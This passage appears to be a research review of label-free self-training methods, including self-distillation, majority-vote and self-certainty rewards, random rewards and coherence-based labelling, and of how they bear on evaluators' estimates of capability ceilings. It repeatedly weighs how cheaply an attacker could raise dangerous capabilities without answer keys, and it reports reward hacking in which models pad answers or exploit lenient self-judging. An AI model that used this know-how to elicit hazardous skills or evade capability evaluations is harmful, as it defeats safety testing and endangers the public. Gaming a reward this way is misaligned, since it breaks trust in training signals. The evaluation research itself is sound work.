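A B200 can perform about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At a fifth of that speed, eight of them would need between 7 and 37 hours to retrain Qwen3-30B-Instruct. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a run that used eight GPUs for 8.3 hours at $500, or about $7.50 per GPU-hour. At that price, the retraining would cost between $450 and $2,200, and less if most solutions were short. The thinking models trained for only 300 steps, about an eighth as many as the Instruct model. Generating the 10,000 samples would add to the cost, but probably not enough to change its order of magnitude.

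The recipe also takes little skill. Amirani Labs' *mlx-ssd*, an independent implementation for Apple computers, includes the study's settings as presets, so a user only has to name a model and run two commands to sample and train.

### Locks and forks

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as after `if n ==`, only one next token is right, and the model usually gives it a high probability. At a "fork", several tokens could each begin a good solution. For example, the body of a function might start with a loop or a recursive call. A low temperature helps at locks by suppressing unlikely tokens, while a higher one helps at forks by letting the model try different approaches. But the whole response is normally generated at one temperature, which has to be a compromise between the two.

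SSD can affect locks and forks differently even though it applies the same rule everywhere. Suppose the trainer samples at a temperature of 1.6 and then applies top-p truncation with p = 0.8, the settings for Qwen3-30B-Instruct. At one lock, the model gives the right token a probability of 96% and four wrong tokens 1% each. The temperature lowers the right token to 81%. That alone meets the 80% threshold, so truncation removes the other four, and the model trains towards 100% on the right token. At one fork, four options have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The temperature makes these 41%, 30%, 19% and 10%, truncation drops the last, and rescaling gives about 45%, 33% and 21%. The distribution is now sharper at the lock and more even among the surviving options at the fork.

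The training loss at each position splits into three terms that correspond to these effects:

loss = −log K + (1 − T)·H + T·D + constant.

T is the sampling temperature, and K is the total probability that the model being trained assigns to the tokens kept after truncation. H is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability among those tokens. D is the KL divergence between the training target and the model's distribution over those tokens, after the same temperature change.

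The first term falls as K rises, so minimising it moves probability away from the discarded tokens. In the second term, 1 − T is negative when T is above 1, so the optimiser lowers the loss by raising H, which makes the probabilities of the surviving tokens more even. If only one token survived, H is zero and this term has no effect. The third term keeps the relative preferences among the surviving tokens close to those of the starting model. With T = 1 and no truncation, the first two terms vanish and the third is already at its minimum, so training on unaltered samples has no effect on average.

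Zhang and colleagues built a toy model in which a successful response must pass through a starting choice, one fork and three locks. At temperature 1, SSD raises the probability of the right token at each lock from 75% to 94.8%, and the chance of passing all three from 42% to 85%. The original model succeeds 8.3% of the time at its best temperature, 0.64, and the retrained one 13.8% of the time at its best, 2.09. The retrained model does better because the right tokens at the locks stay likely at a temperature high enough to explore the fork. Zhang and colleagues designed the toy model to contain this conflict between the locks and the fork, so it shows only that the mechanism can work. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they found that the retrained model put more of its probability on the top few tokens overall, yet kept a wider range of likely tokens when they raised the temperature.

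### Could the evaluator have found the gain by changing the temperature?

SSD would pose no problem for a careful evaluator if a better temperature produced the same gain. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the original models at a range of temperatures. Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5%, and its best score was 11.8 points below the retrained model's. The gap at the best temperature was 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 2.2 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 1.1 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. They reported no gap for the other two models.

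They also prove a limit on what changing the sampling settings can achieve. A program can apply temperature, top-k and top-p in any order, but it always keeps some number of the model's top-ranked tokens and raises their probabilities to a single power. It therefore can't keep the third-ranked token while dropping the second, or flatten the forks while sharpening the locks. Retraining can do both. Neither the proof nor the temperature tests covered methods that compare finished samples, such as voting.

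One experiment set the sampling temperature to 2 and used no truncation. About 62% of the samples contained no extractable code, and many that began sensibly turned into gibberish in several languages. After fine-tuning on these samples, Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored 48.1% on pass@1 and 64.0% on pass@5, gains of 5.7 and 10.5 percentage points. The model can't have learned to program from these samples, so the gains must come mostly from changes in its token probabilities.

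This experiment supports the general idea better than the detailed explanation. In theory, without truncation, a model that fits its training data perfectly behaves like the original model sampled at the training temperature multiplied by the test temperature. In the best run that product was 1.8, so an evaluator should have been able to get 48.1% from the original model by raising its temperature, but the best score in the published temperature tests was 43.5%. One possible reason is that those tests used the truncation recommended for the original model (p = 0.8), whereas the retrained model used p = 0.95. Another is that the retrained model fit its data imperfectly in a way that happened to help. Sampling from the original model at a temperature of 1.8 with p = 0.95 would help to decide between these explanations.

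### How far to trust the headline figure

The 12.9-point gain probably overstates what someone would get without a way to score the results. The researchers ran a large search over sampling and test temperatures and scored it on LiveCodeBench version 6, the same benchmark used to report the gain. The paper describes no separate set of problems for choosing settings. The final settings also differ between models, with sampling temperatures from 0.8 to 1.6 and test temperatures from 0.7 to 1.1.

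The best run in that search reached 49.7%, 5.6 points below the headline run's 55.3%. According to the appendix, the search used fewer training steps than the main experiments to limit compute. The settings also differed, with a sampling temperature of 2 in the best search run and 1.6 in the headline run. The paper doesn't separate the effects of training length and settings, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from longer training.

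Version 5 of the benchmark is a cleaner check, since it has 374 mostly older problems and the researchers did not use it to search for settings. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained less on it than on the version used for the search (8.5 points versus 12.9), but Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained more (11.4 versus 7.5). Choosing settings on the test set therefore can't explain the whole effect. The gibberish experiment also supports this conclusion, since 62 of the 100 combinations of checkpoint and test temperature beat the original model. An attacker who guessed sensible settings, or copied the published ones, would have a good chance of some improvement without any scored test.

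The stronger models' gains are less certain. On version 5, Qwen3-30B-Thinking improved by just 0.8 points. On version 6, GPT-OSS-20B's reported gain of 5.3 points does not match the paper's breakdown by difficulty, which shows a gain of 3.3 points on easy problems, a loss of 0.8 on medium ones and a gain of 1.7 on hard ones. A weighted average of those numbers cannot exceed 3.3. The mix of difficulties implied by the other models' scores would give an overall gain of about 1.3 points. The same calculation for Qwen3-30B-Thinking gives 3.5 points instead of the reported 2.1, so the errors do not all overstate the method's benefit. The researchers also tested the original GPT-OSS-20B without truncation and the retrained one with it, which could account for some of the difference. The summary on Apple's research site mentions only the Qwen and Llama models.

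The study does not report whether the retrained models wrote longer answers. This matters because an instruct model that does more working before it writes code may score higher, and an evaluator could ask for more working in the prompt. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a related method that shows the model extra information during training nearly doubled the average output of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, from about 23,000 to 43,000 tokens, while its accuracy fell by more than 9 points. Small gains can also depend on the test temperature. In the same experiments, Qwen3-1.7B improved by 1.4 points at a temperature of 0.6 but got worse by 1.5 points at 1.0.

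The most useful comparison in Apple's table for estimating a capability ceiling is with Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a model of the same size from the same developer, which scored 66.1% without self-training. The developer's conventional post-training had therefore produced a model 23.7 points better than the instruct version. SSD closed only about half of that gap, and a little over a third of the corresponding gap at the 4B size. The thinking models use far more computation per answer, so the comparison isn't like for like, but an evaluator who wants to know what a set of weights can be brought to do should count that computation as elicitation. An evaluator who measured only the instruct model, with or without SSD, would set the ceiling far too low, while one who measured the thinking model would be off by a few points at most.

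The best current systems reason at length before they answer, so the results from the thinking models are more likely to apply to them. None of these experiments tested SSD on a model with more than 30 billion parameters.

### Effects outside competitive programming

The retrained models were also tested, with no further training, on mathematics, general programming and general knowledge. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's scores all changed by less than two points. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 80.2% to 80.1%. If SSD on programming problems had brought out unused ability across subjects, some of these scores should have risen clearly. The gain was mostly limited to problems like those in the training prompts, so an attacker would probably need prompts from the dangerous subject itself.

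Despite the improvement, smaller models sometimes got worse at other tasks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct dropped from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 47.5% to 31.7% on a set of shell-scripting tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the same competition because it often replied with a block of code when the answer should have been a number.

On another test, which asks for an input that makes a program produce a given output, Qwen3-4B-Thinking rose from 43.0% to 52.4%. The supposedly weaker instruct version scored 85.5% before any self-training. A gap that wide suggests that the thinking model was failing for some superficial reason, such as the form of its answers, and that SSD fixed part of the problem. Evaluators who follow METR's guidelines would look for such failures before reporting a score.

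### What other groups found

The closest independent test gave the opposite result. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered solutions to programming questions, and it then scored lower than the original model on versions 5 and 6 of LiveCodeBench. They picked checkpoints using a separate set of older problems, which makes their test stricter than Apple's.

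The replication was not exact, however. They used an earlier Qwen3-4B and different questions, and they sampled at a temperature of 0.8, while Zhang and colleagues used 1.6 for their comparable model. Below a temperature of 1, the second term of the loss changes sign and training makes the forks narrower. Zhang and colleagues used 0.8 for only one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gained just 0.8 points on version 5. The two studies are compatible if SSD needs both a high sampling temperature and truncation, but nobody has yet confirmed this by running both temperatures on the same model.

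Lee and Liang obtained gains once the model filtered its own solutions. For each solution, the model judged whether it could reconstruct the original question from it, whether the facts and logic were sound, and whether the answer was correct. It repeated each judgement five times, and the researchers kept only solutions that passed every time. Training on those raised Qwen3-4B from 45.1% to 49.0% on version 5 and from 37.5% to 41.9% on version 6. The method is still label-free, since the model does all the checking. It also worked in mathematics and science, with a gain of 10 points on the 2026 AIME.

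An evaluator could have found almost all of that mathematics gain without training. On the AIME, the original Qwen3-4B scored 59.3% with a single attempt, and the trained model scored 69.3%. The original reached 68.0% when it wrote up to eight solutions per question and applied the same checks at test time. This took up to 168 calls to the model per question, so training mainly reduced the computation needed to use the ability.

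Filtering can help even though Apple's method succeeded on gibberish, because the two can work in different ways. SSD changes how the model chooses among tokens, while a filter adds information about which whole programs are good. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) isolates the filter's effect by changing only the filter and keeping the rest of the training fixed. It finds that, with an outside verifier, the difference in results is caused by the filter's precision (the share of accepted programs that are correct). Someone with a reliable check of success should therefore expect to do better than SSD.

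The experiments by Light and colleagues are closer to hacking, because they train agents to repair real software over many steps with tools. The agent attempts a task, writes an explanation of what went right or wrong, and trains only on the explanation. Qwen3.5-4B rose from 44.2% to 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, and did equally well when the researchers withheld the final verdict on each attempt. This is close to label-free training, but the agent could still run its own tests, and the researchers had used graded attempts to pick training problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Ten updates were enough to raise the score to 49.0%. They took 1.3 hours on eight GPUs, which would cost about $80 at the researchers' prices.

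Light and colleagues also report that the method can work even when the model starts with no successes. On two tasks that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts, training on each task alone raised the success rate to 1.8% and 3.3%. This would be important for capability ceilings if it held up, but 64 straight failures are statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 4.6%, so the original model may already have been able to solve both tasks occasionally.

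Outside programming, *Learning from Self-Generated Responses* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on its own attempts, giving more weight to those that it rated as reliable or had been uncertain about while writing. With no reference answers in training, the average over eleven reasoning benchmarks rose by 8.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.1 for Qwen3-8B. As in Apple's results, the model with the higher starting score gained much less. More than a third of the 4B model's gain came from one science benchmark, where its score rose from 35.8% to 70.7%. The untrained 8B model already scored 75.7% there. So large a gain after 150 training steps suggests that the 4B model's original score had badly understated its knowledge.

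### Self-distillation with the answers in view

Another family of methods is also called self-distillation, but it uses privileged information, such as a correct solution or the error messages from a failed test. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees this information along with the question. A second copy, the student, sees only the question and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two such methods, SDPO and OPSD. Both use correct solutions or feedback, so neither is label-free, and their failures don't show that SSD fails.

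SDPO's reported success in programming depended on how its developers tested it. They trained the model on every problem in LiveCodeBench version 6 using half of the test cases, then scored it on the same problems using all of the test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues instead trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. They compared SDPO with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that here rewards the model for writing programs that pass tests.

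| Model | SDPO, unseen problems | GRPO, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 points | +3.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 points | +4.9 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | −9.9 points | +2.6 points |

On the training problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 23.1 points on the test cases used in training and by 18.4 points on held-out test cases. The model had learned to solve those problems properly, but the skill did not carry over to others. The pattern was similar in science. After SDPO training on one of four scientific subjects, Qwen3-8B's scores in the other domains fell by 7 to 17 points on average, whereas GRPO training left them about the same or slightly higher.

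OPSD failed for a different reason. Its teacher made nearly the same predictions with or without the reference solution, so the solution is unlikely to have caused the gains. Most of the benefit came from running the teacher in thinking mode, because the student copied the teacher's habits while answering with thinking mode off. An evaluator could have turned on thinking mode instead of training the student.

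Apple's study avoids SDPO's flaw because its training prompts and test problems came from different datasets. But generalisation matters less to an attacker than to a researcher. An attacker who wants to break into one system, and can tell when an attempt succeeds, could train on that task and would not care if the model became worse at everything else.

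## Reinforcement learning on the model's own confidence and agreement

Reinforcement learning with intrinsic rewards favours samples that the model is confident in or that agree with one another, whereas simple self-distillation trains on every sample the model writes. In 2025, such rewards raised some models' maths scores by more than 30 points without using reference answers in training. The largest gain from simple self-distillation in programming was about 13 points.

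### Two families of reward

Certainty rewards measure how sure the model was while it wrote a response. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a reward called self-certainty. It compares the model's next-token probabilities with a uniform distribution U, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ KL(U ‖ π(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎)),

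where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The KL divergence is zero when the model has no preference among tokens, and it grows as the probabilities become more uneven. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% score 0.12, while 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.08. Other certainty rewards use low entropy, which also means that the model concentrates its probability on few tokens, or the probability of the whole response.

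To reward agreement, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use the majority vote over N samples:

r(x, yᵢ) = 1 if ans(yᵢ) is the most common of ans(y₁), …, ans(y_N), and 0 otherwise.

TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the unlabelled questions of the test itself.

Both papers use their rewards in GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If six of eight responses agree, the average reward is 0.75, so those six each score +0.58 and the other two each score −1.73. The optimiser then makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all eight agree, every score is zero and the question has no further effect.

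### The gains reported in 2025

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on four benchmarks: the maths competitions AIME 2024 and AMC, the 500 competition problems of MATH-500, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model answered each question 64 times to produce the vote, and the update used 32 of those responses. The table gives single-attempt accuracy before and after training.

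| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

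The science results matter most for capability ceilings, because GPQA resembles a test of dangerous knowledge far more than competition maths does. Changes in GPQA scores ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9. Maths gains extended beyond weakly trained models. A reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Llama improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems, separate from the test problems, with self-certainty as the only reward. Its score rose from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH-500 and from 67.3% to 79.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Training on correct answers gave scores of 63.6% and 82.6%. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the self-certainty model's score rose from 9.3% to 15.3% despite training only on maths, while the score of the model trained on correct answers fell slightly to 8.5%.

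Part of these gains came from repairing failures that have little to do with ability. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but the original model had produced repetitive nonsense when the researchers prompted it in a chat format. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test that they ran in its own format, it scored 29.7% before training and 31.0% after. TTRL's results suggest a similar repair. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 36.3% on the middle one, a pattern that a lack of mathematical skill would not explain. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a cap of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct.

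Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with worked examples in its prompt, since adding those requires no training. By a similar standard, TTRL's gain on MATH-500 is smaller but still positive. Tomihari and Sato got 68.3% from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 competition problems by lowering the temperature, so perhaps 15 of the 37 points that TTRL added could not have been gained that way.

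### Beyond the majority vote

In theory, an evaluator can forecast the result of majority-vote training by measuring the starting model's majority-vote accuracy, but TTRL exceeded that forecast. He et al., some of whom also developed TTRL, drew 1,024 samples per question from each of two models before TTRL training and took the most common answer. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 37.3% accuracy and Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 50.8%. After TTRL, single attempts scored 48.9% and 68.1%, or 11.6 and 17.3 points higher. He et al. label the benchmark AIME 2024, but the scores match those that Zuo et al. report for AMC.

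The forecast fails because it treats each question separately and assumes a fixed vote. In TTRL, the votes come from the latest version of the model, so anything it learns on one question can improve the vote on another. A majority vote from the starting model is still a much better estimate of the ceiling than a single attempt, but an evaluator who treats it as an upper bound could be wrong by more than 10 points.

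Zuo and colleagues also argue that the method copes with wrong votes because most responses still receive the correct reward. On AIME 2024, the winning answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct on only 37% of questions at the start, yet 92% of responses received the reward that an answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that, when the winner was wrong, most of them differed from it and correctly received a 0. The 92% figure overstates how well the method works, because when the winning answer is wrong, every response that earns a 1 is also wrong and the update still moves probability towards a mistake. The improvement more likely came from questions with a correct winner and from habits that carried over between questions.

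Evidence also conflicts on how well the method works across models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran TTRL on ten models. The Qwen models improved consistently, but the Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing. Zuo and colleagues, however, had reported an average gain of 8 points for a Llama model.

### What happens when training continues

He et al. tested how long the gains last. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, on about 17,000 maths problems, once with rewards based on the majority vote among eight samples and once with rewards based on the correct answers. They tested both versions on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, with 32 attempts per problem. Early on, majority-vote training matched or beat training on correct answers. Then accuracy fell while agreement among the samples, and therefore the reward, kept rising.

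Better settings delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Drawing 32 samples per question made each vote more reliable but caused collapse within 180 steps, because a stronger consensus speeds up sharpening. With eight samples or fewer, the model got through a full pass of the data without collapsing. Splitting each batch into updates on one question at a time caused collapse within 20 steps, since most updates then used rewards from an outdated version of the model. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data.

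They compared five intrinsic rewards and found three patterns of failure.

- **Gradual degradation.** Self-certainty and majority voting declined slowly and kept their accuracy longest.
- **Length collapse.** With the probability of the whole response as the reward, answers became very short, since short responses tend to be more probable.
- **Repetition collapse.** Rewards based on average entropy or average log-probability led the model to pad its answers with repeated text, since a phrase that has just appeared is easy to predict.

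He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, but their appendix contains a partial exception. Self-certainty remained stable whatever the number of samples per question, although it brought little improvement. Zhao and colleagues found that this stability depends on computing the reward with the current model. When they used a frozen copy of the original model, the trained model learned within about 100 steps to raise its score by adding an unrelated, already solved problem to its answers, and accuracy collapsed. More recent work, such as *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), tries to sustain the gains by using certainty selectively. Its rewards don't depend on comparing final answers, so in principle they would also apply to free text such as an attack plan.

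Asking the model to check its own answers avoided the collapse in another experiment by He and colleagues. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 7 + 5 for a target of 26. The model wrote an expression, then judged it under a separate prompt, and the judgement served as the reward. Around step 200 the model began to exploit its own lenient judging, but the judgements then recovered and true accuracy kept rising. The accuracy of an instruction-trained Qwen3-1.7B rose from just above 60% to over 80%. He and colleagues class this reward as external, but like Lee and Liang's filter, it is label-free. Countdown is unusually favourable to this method because checking an expression takes only simple arithmetic. Even so, the pretrained version of the model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

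### Single problems and small sets

The early gains could come from correcting mistakes or from reinforcing answers the model was already most likely to give. To distinguish between these, He et al. picked 25 problems at random from MATH-500 and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one alone for 100 rounds, rewarding responses with a high average log-probability. The greedy answer went from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model grew more confident in the answer it had started with.

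He and colleagues found that such training can still correct answers to other problems. They did six runs, each on one problem whose highest-reward response was mostly wrong, and tested only two unseen problems. Both had gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so the model was evidently already close to solving them. The result shows that such transfer is possible but is little evidence of how common it is.

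A larger test makes the transfer more convincing. The researchers selected 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps of training on them, every majority answer was still wrong, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had risen. The model cannot have learned any mathematics from those labels, so it must have picked up something more general, such as a better way of laying out its work or finishing an answer.

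Small training sets also protected the model from collapse. When He and colleagues trained it for 600 steps, it stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They got the same result when they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds. They argue that a small set lets the model fit individual problems without changing much else. The KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057 after training on 32 problems and about twice that after training on 512.

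When He and colleagues trained a model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and tested it on the same problems, accuracy rose and then held steady. This result favours an attacker, who may have only a few dozen prompts on a dangerous subject and may care about only a few tasks.

### Stopping before the collapse

A trainer can save a copy of the model every few steps and keep the best one, so collapse after 1,000 steps does not make a model safe. The capability ceiling therefore depends on peak accuracy. He et al. could identify the peak because they had answer keys. Without an answer key, the obvious signals do not show when accuracy peaks, because agreement rises and entropy falls both before and after that point. Wang et al. write that better methods are harder to design because there is no formal framework for judging when a model's self-generated labels are reliable.

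An attacker could work around the problem in several ways. Reading a few responses would reveal some failures, such as very short or repetitive answers, although the slow decline under majority voting is harder to spot. With a set of about 100 prompts, the attacker may not need to stop training early. An attacker could also compare saved copies of the model on a short exam with known answers. On fifty questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is too large to find the exact peak but small enough to reveal a collapse. The method would then no longer be strictly label-free, but it would need far fewer answers than labelled training, and the attacker could take them from a public exam.

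An evaluator with a scored proxy test can use it to choose the best copy, so the evaluator's estimate will be somewhat higher than what an attacker without answers would achieve. Overestimating is the safer error. The main uncertainty is the effect of scale. In He and colleagues' experiments, larger models collapsed sooner than smaller ones from the same family, whereas Zuo and colleagues found that larger models gained at least as much as smaller ones. Neither group trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

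He and colleagues also use the collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of responses whose majority-vote reward matches the one an answer key would give. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more, and the step predicted the gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. Measuring it for all seven models took about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for the full training with correct answers.

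The paper presents the measure as needing no correct answers, but its formula for reward accuracy uses them, so an attacker without an answer key could not compute it. The measure would also be a poor signal for when to stop training, because reward accuracy below 1% means that almost every response repeats a wrong consensus, and the model has lost its useful ability long before then. Evaluators have answer keys for their proxy tests, so they could use the measure to decide which models most need a full training test. The evidence covers only seven models and one subject, which is too little to justify relying on the measure for more than that.

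### Random rewards

If training on wrong answers can help, the reward may not need to depend on correctness at all. Shao and colleagues tested this by randomly deciding whether to reward each response. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards and measured the change in its MATH-500 score, which started at 49.4%.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 points |
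| Majority vote | +27.1 points |
| Deliberately wrong answers | +24.1 points |
| Coin toss | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 points |

Majority voting beat random rewards by only 5.7 points, so most of its gain on this model did not require information from the votes. Llama and OLMo models mostly failed to improve with random rewards, and some got worse.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to the model's use of Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run it. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. Coin-toss training raised the share with code to 95.6%. When the researchers forced the original model to begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", it scored 64.4%. That sentence alone produced 15 points of the 21.4-point gain from training, and an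 evaluator could have found it without any training. The same sentence cut Qwen2.5-7B's score by 19.4 points, so elicitation has to suit the model.

Random rewards can also strengthen a model's habits, even though the updates should average to zero, as they do in fine-tuning on unaltered samples. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 90% would reach its upper limit at 108%, which is impossible, so only its lower limit of 72% has an effect. A token at 2% can reach both limits, 1.6% and 2.4%. Clipping therefore limits decreases more than increases for tokens that are already likely, so training on random rewards slowly reinforces the model's existing habits. When the researchers switched clipping off, some runs improved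 by chance and others got worse.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account. It finds that clipping makes the model more deterministic, but that lower entropy alone does not improve accuracy. It attributes the gains partly to the strength of the starting model. A strong model writes fewer wrong responses, so rewarding responses at random does less harm.

### Did the models remember the test?

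*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler explanation, which is that Qwen's training data already included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. Llama-3.1-8B's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen completed no problems word for word and answered only 2% correctly.

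Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Training on correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that random rewards had only helped the model retrieve stored answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this idea by studying how such training switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to recall. Shao and colleagues' own results offer some support for this conclusion. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, the rewards other than correct answers changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

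Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied random rewards to versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its training and tested them on synthetic school maths problems. One version started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, four of which reached 59.0% to 77.5%. In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

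The gains also varied widely. Mao and colleagues tested twelve versions from the later stage of pretraining, and the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with only three versions gaining more than 10. Someone without an answer key could not easily tell a good run from a bad one, so the average across runs is a better guide to the threat than the best run.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, describes the question as open because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping rules. On the evidence so far, memorisation probably explains much of the gain on MATH-500, and better use of existing habits explains the gains on new problems. Neither explanation suggests that random rewards teach new skills. However, memorisation is less reassuring for dangerous knowledge than for maths. A maths score that comes from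 recalling the test doesn't show mathematical ability, but a model that recalls a hazardous procedure from its training data has a dangerous ability, whatever reward brought it out.

Mao and colleagues also provide a formal definition that fits the idea of a capability ceiling. They define a model's reach within a training budget B as

Reach_B(θ₀) = sup_A E[J(A_B(θ₀))],

where θ₀ is the starting model, J is its score on the task, and sup_A takes the best expected result over all the training procedures allowed. Any single procedure gives only a lower bound. The gap between score and reach can be very large. Two versions of OLMo-2 both scored 3.5% on the synthetic problems, but in their best runs with correct-answer rewards they reached 8.5% and 55%. Their test scores alone gave no hint of the difference.

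### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization, which produced the self-generated labels in the Anthropic experiments, chooses labels for a whole set of statements together. It searches for labels that are logically consistent and maximise

Σᵢ log π(labelᵢ | statementᵢ, all the other statements with their labels).

Suppose the statements are ten worked maths solutions to be labelled true or false. If the labels follow correctness, the model can infer the pattern from nine of them and confidently predict the tenth. Random labels have no pattern, so they score badly. Once the search has found a high-scoring set of labels, the trainer fine-tunes the model on it.

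Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, note that the training sets on which the method matched correct labels were small. They also argue that standard benchmarks are too easy for such methods, and built harder ones around three problems a real user would face.

The first problem is that correctness may not be the most noticeable pattern in the data. Labels that track a solution's length could predict one another as well as labels that track its correctness. Canavan and colleagues took pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and altered a randomly chosen one by adding punctuation, changing its tense or saying that a character agreed with it. In another test, they asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, but most methods sorted the statements by political leaning.

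Unbalanced data is another difficulty. A test of detecting malicious computer commands used training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, because someone without labels can't ensure that the data includes both safe and malicious examples. The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions.

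No technique performed reliably on any of the three challenges. Combining several predictors helped only partly, as did adding correct labels from an easier task. Some methods even had an advantage a real user would lack, because the researchers used correct answers to decide which end of a scale meant "true".

Canavan and colleagues did not test the full coherence search. They used a procedure that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples after seeing its earlier labels. Other work had found this procedure similarly accurate. They also used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and asked for verdicts without reasoning, so a current model that reasons first might do better. For dangerous subjects, the most likely failure is that the labels follow a misleading pattern. A model with shallow knowledge of a laboratory technique may detect whether a protocol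 sounds expert more easily than whether it works. An attacker who trained on the resulting labels would get more convincing protocols but could not tell from the text whether they had become more accurate.

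## Can repeated sampling reveal the ceiling without training?

If self-training only moves probability among answers that a model can already give, then the starting model occasionally does whatever the retrained model does reliably. Evaluators could then test for the effects of self-training without training anything, which would be much easier. They could draw many samples from the starting model and report pass@k and majority-vote accuracy. The first would show which problems the model can solve at all, and the second would show which of those it is likely to solve reliably after training on its majority votes.

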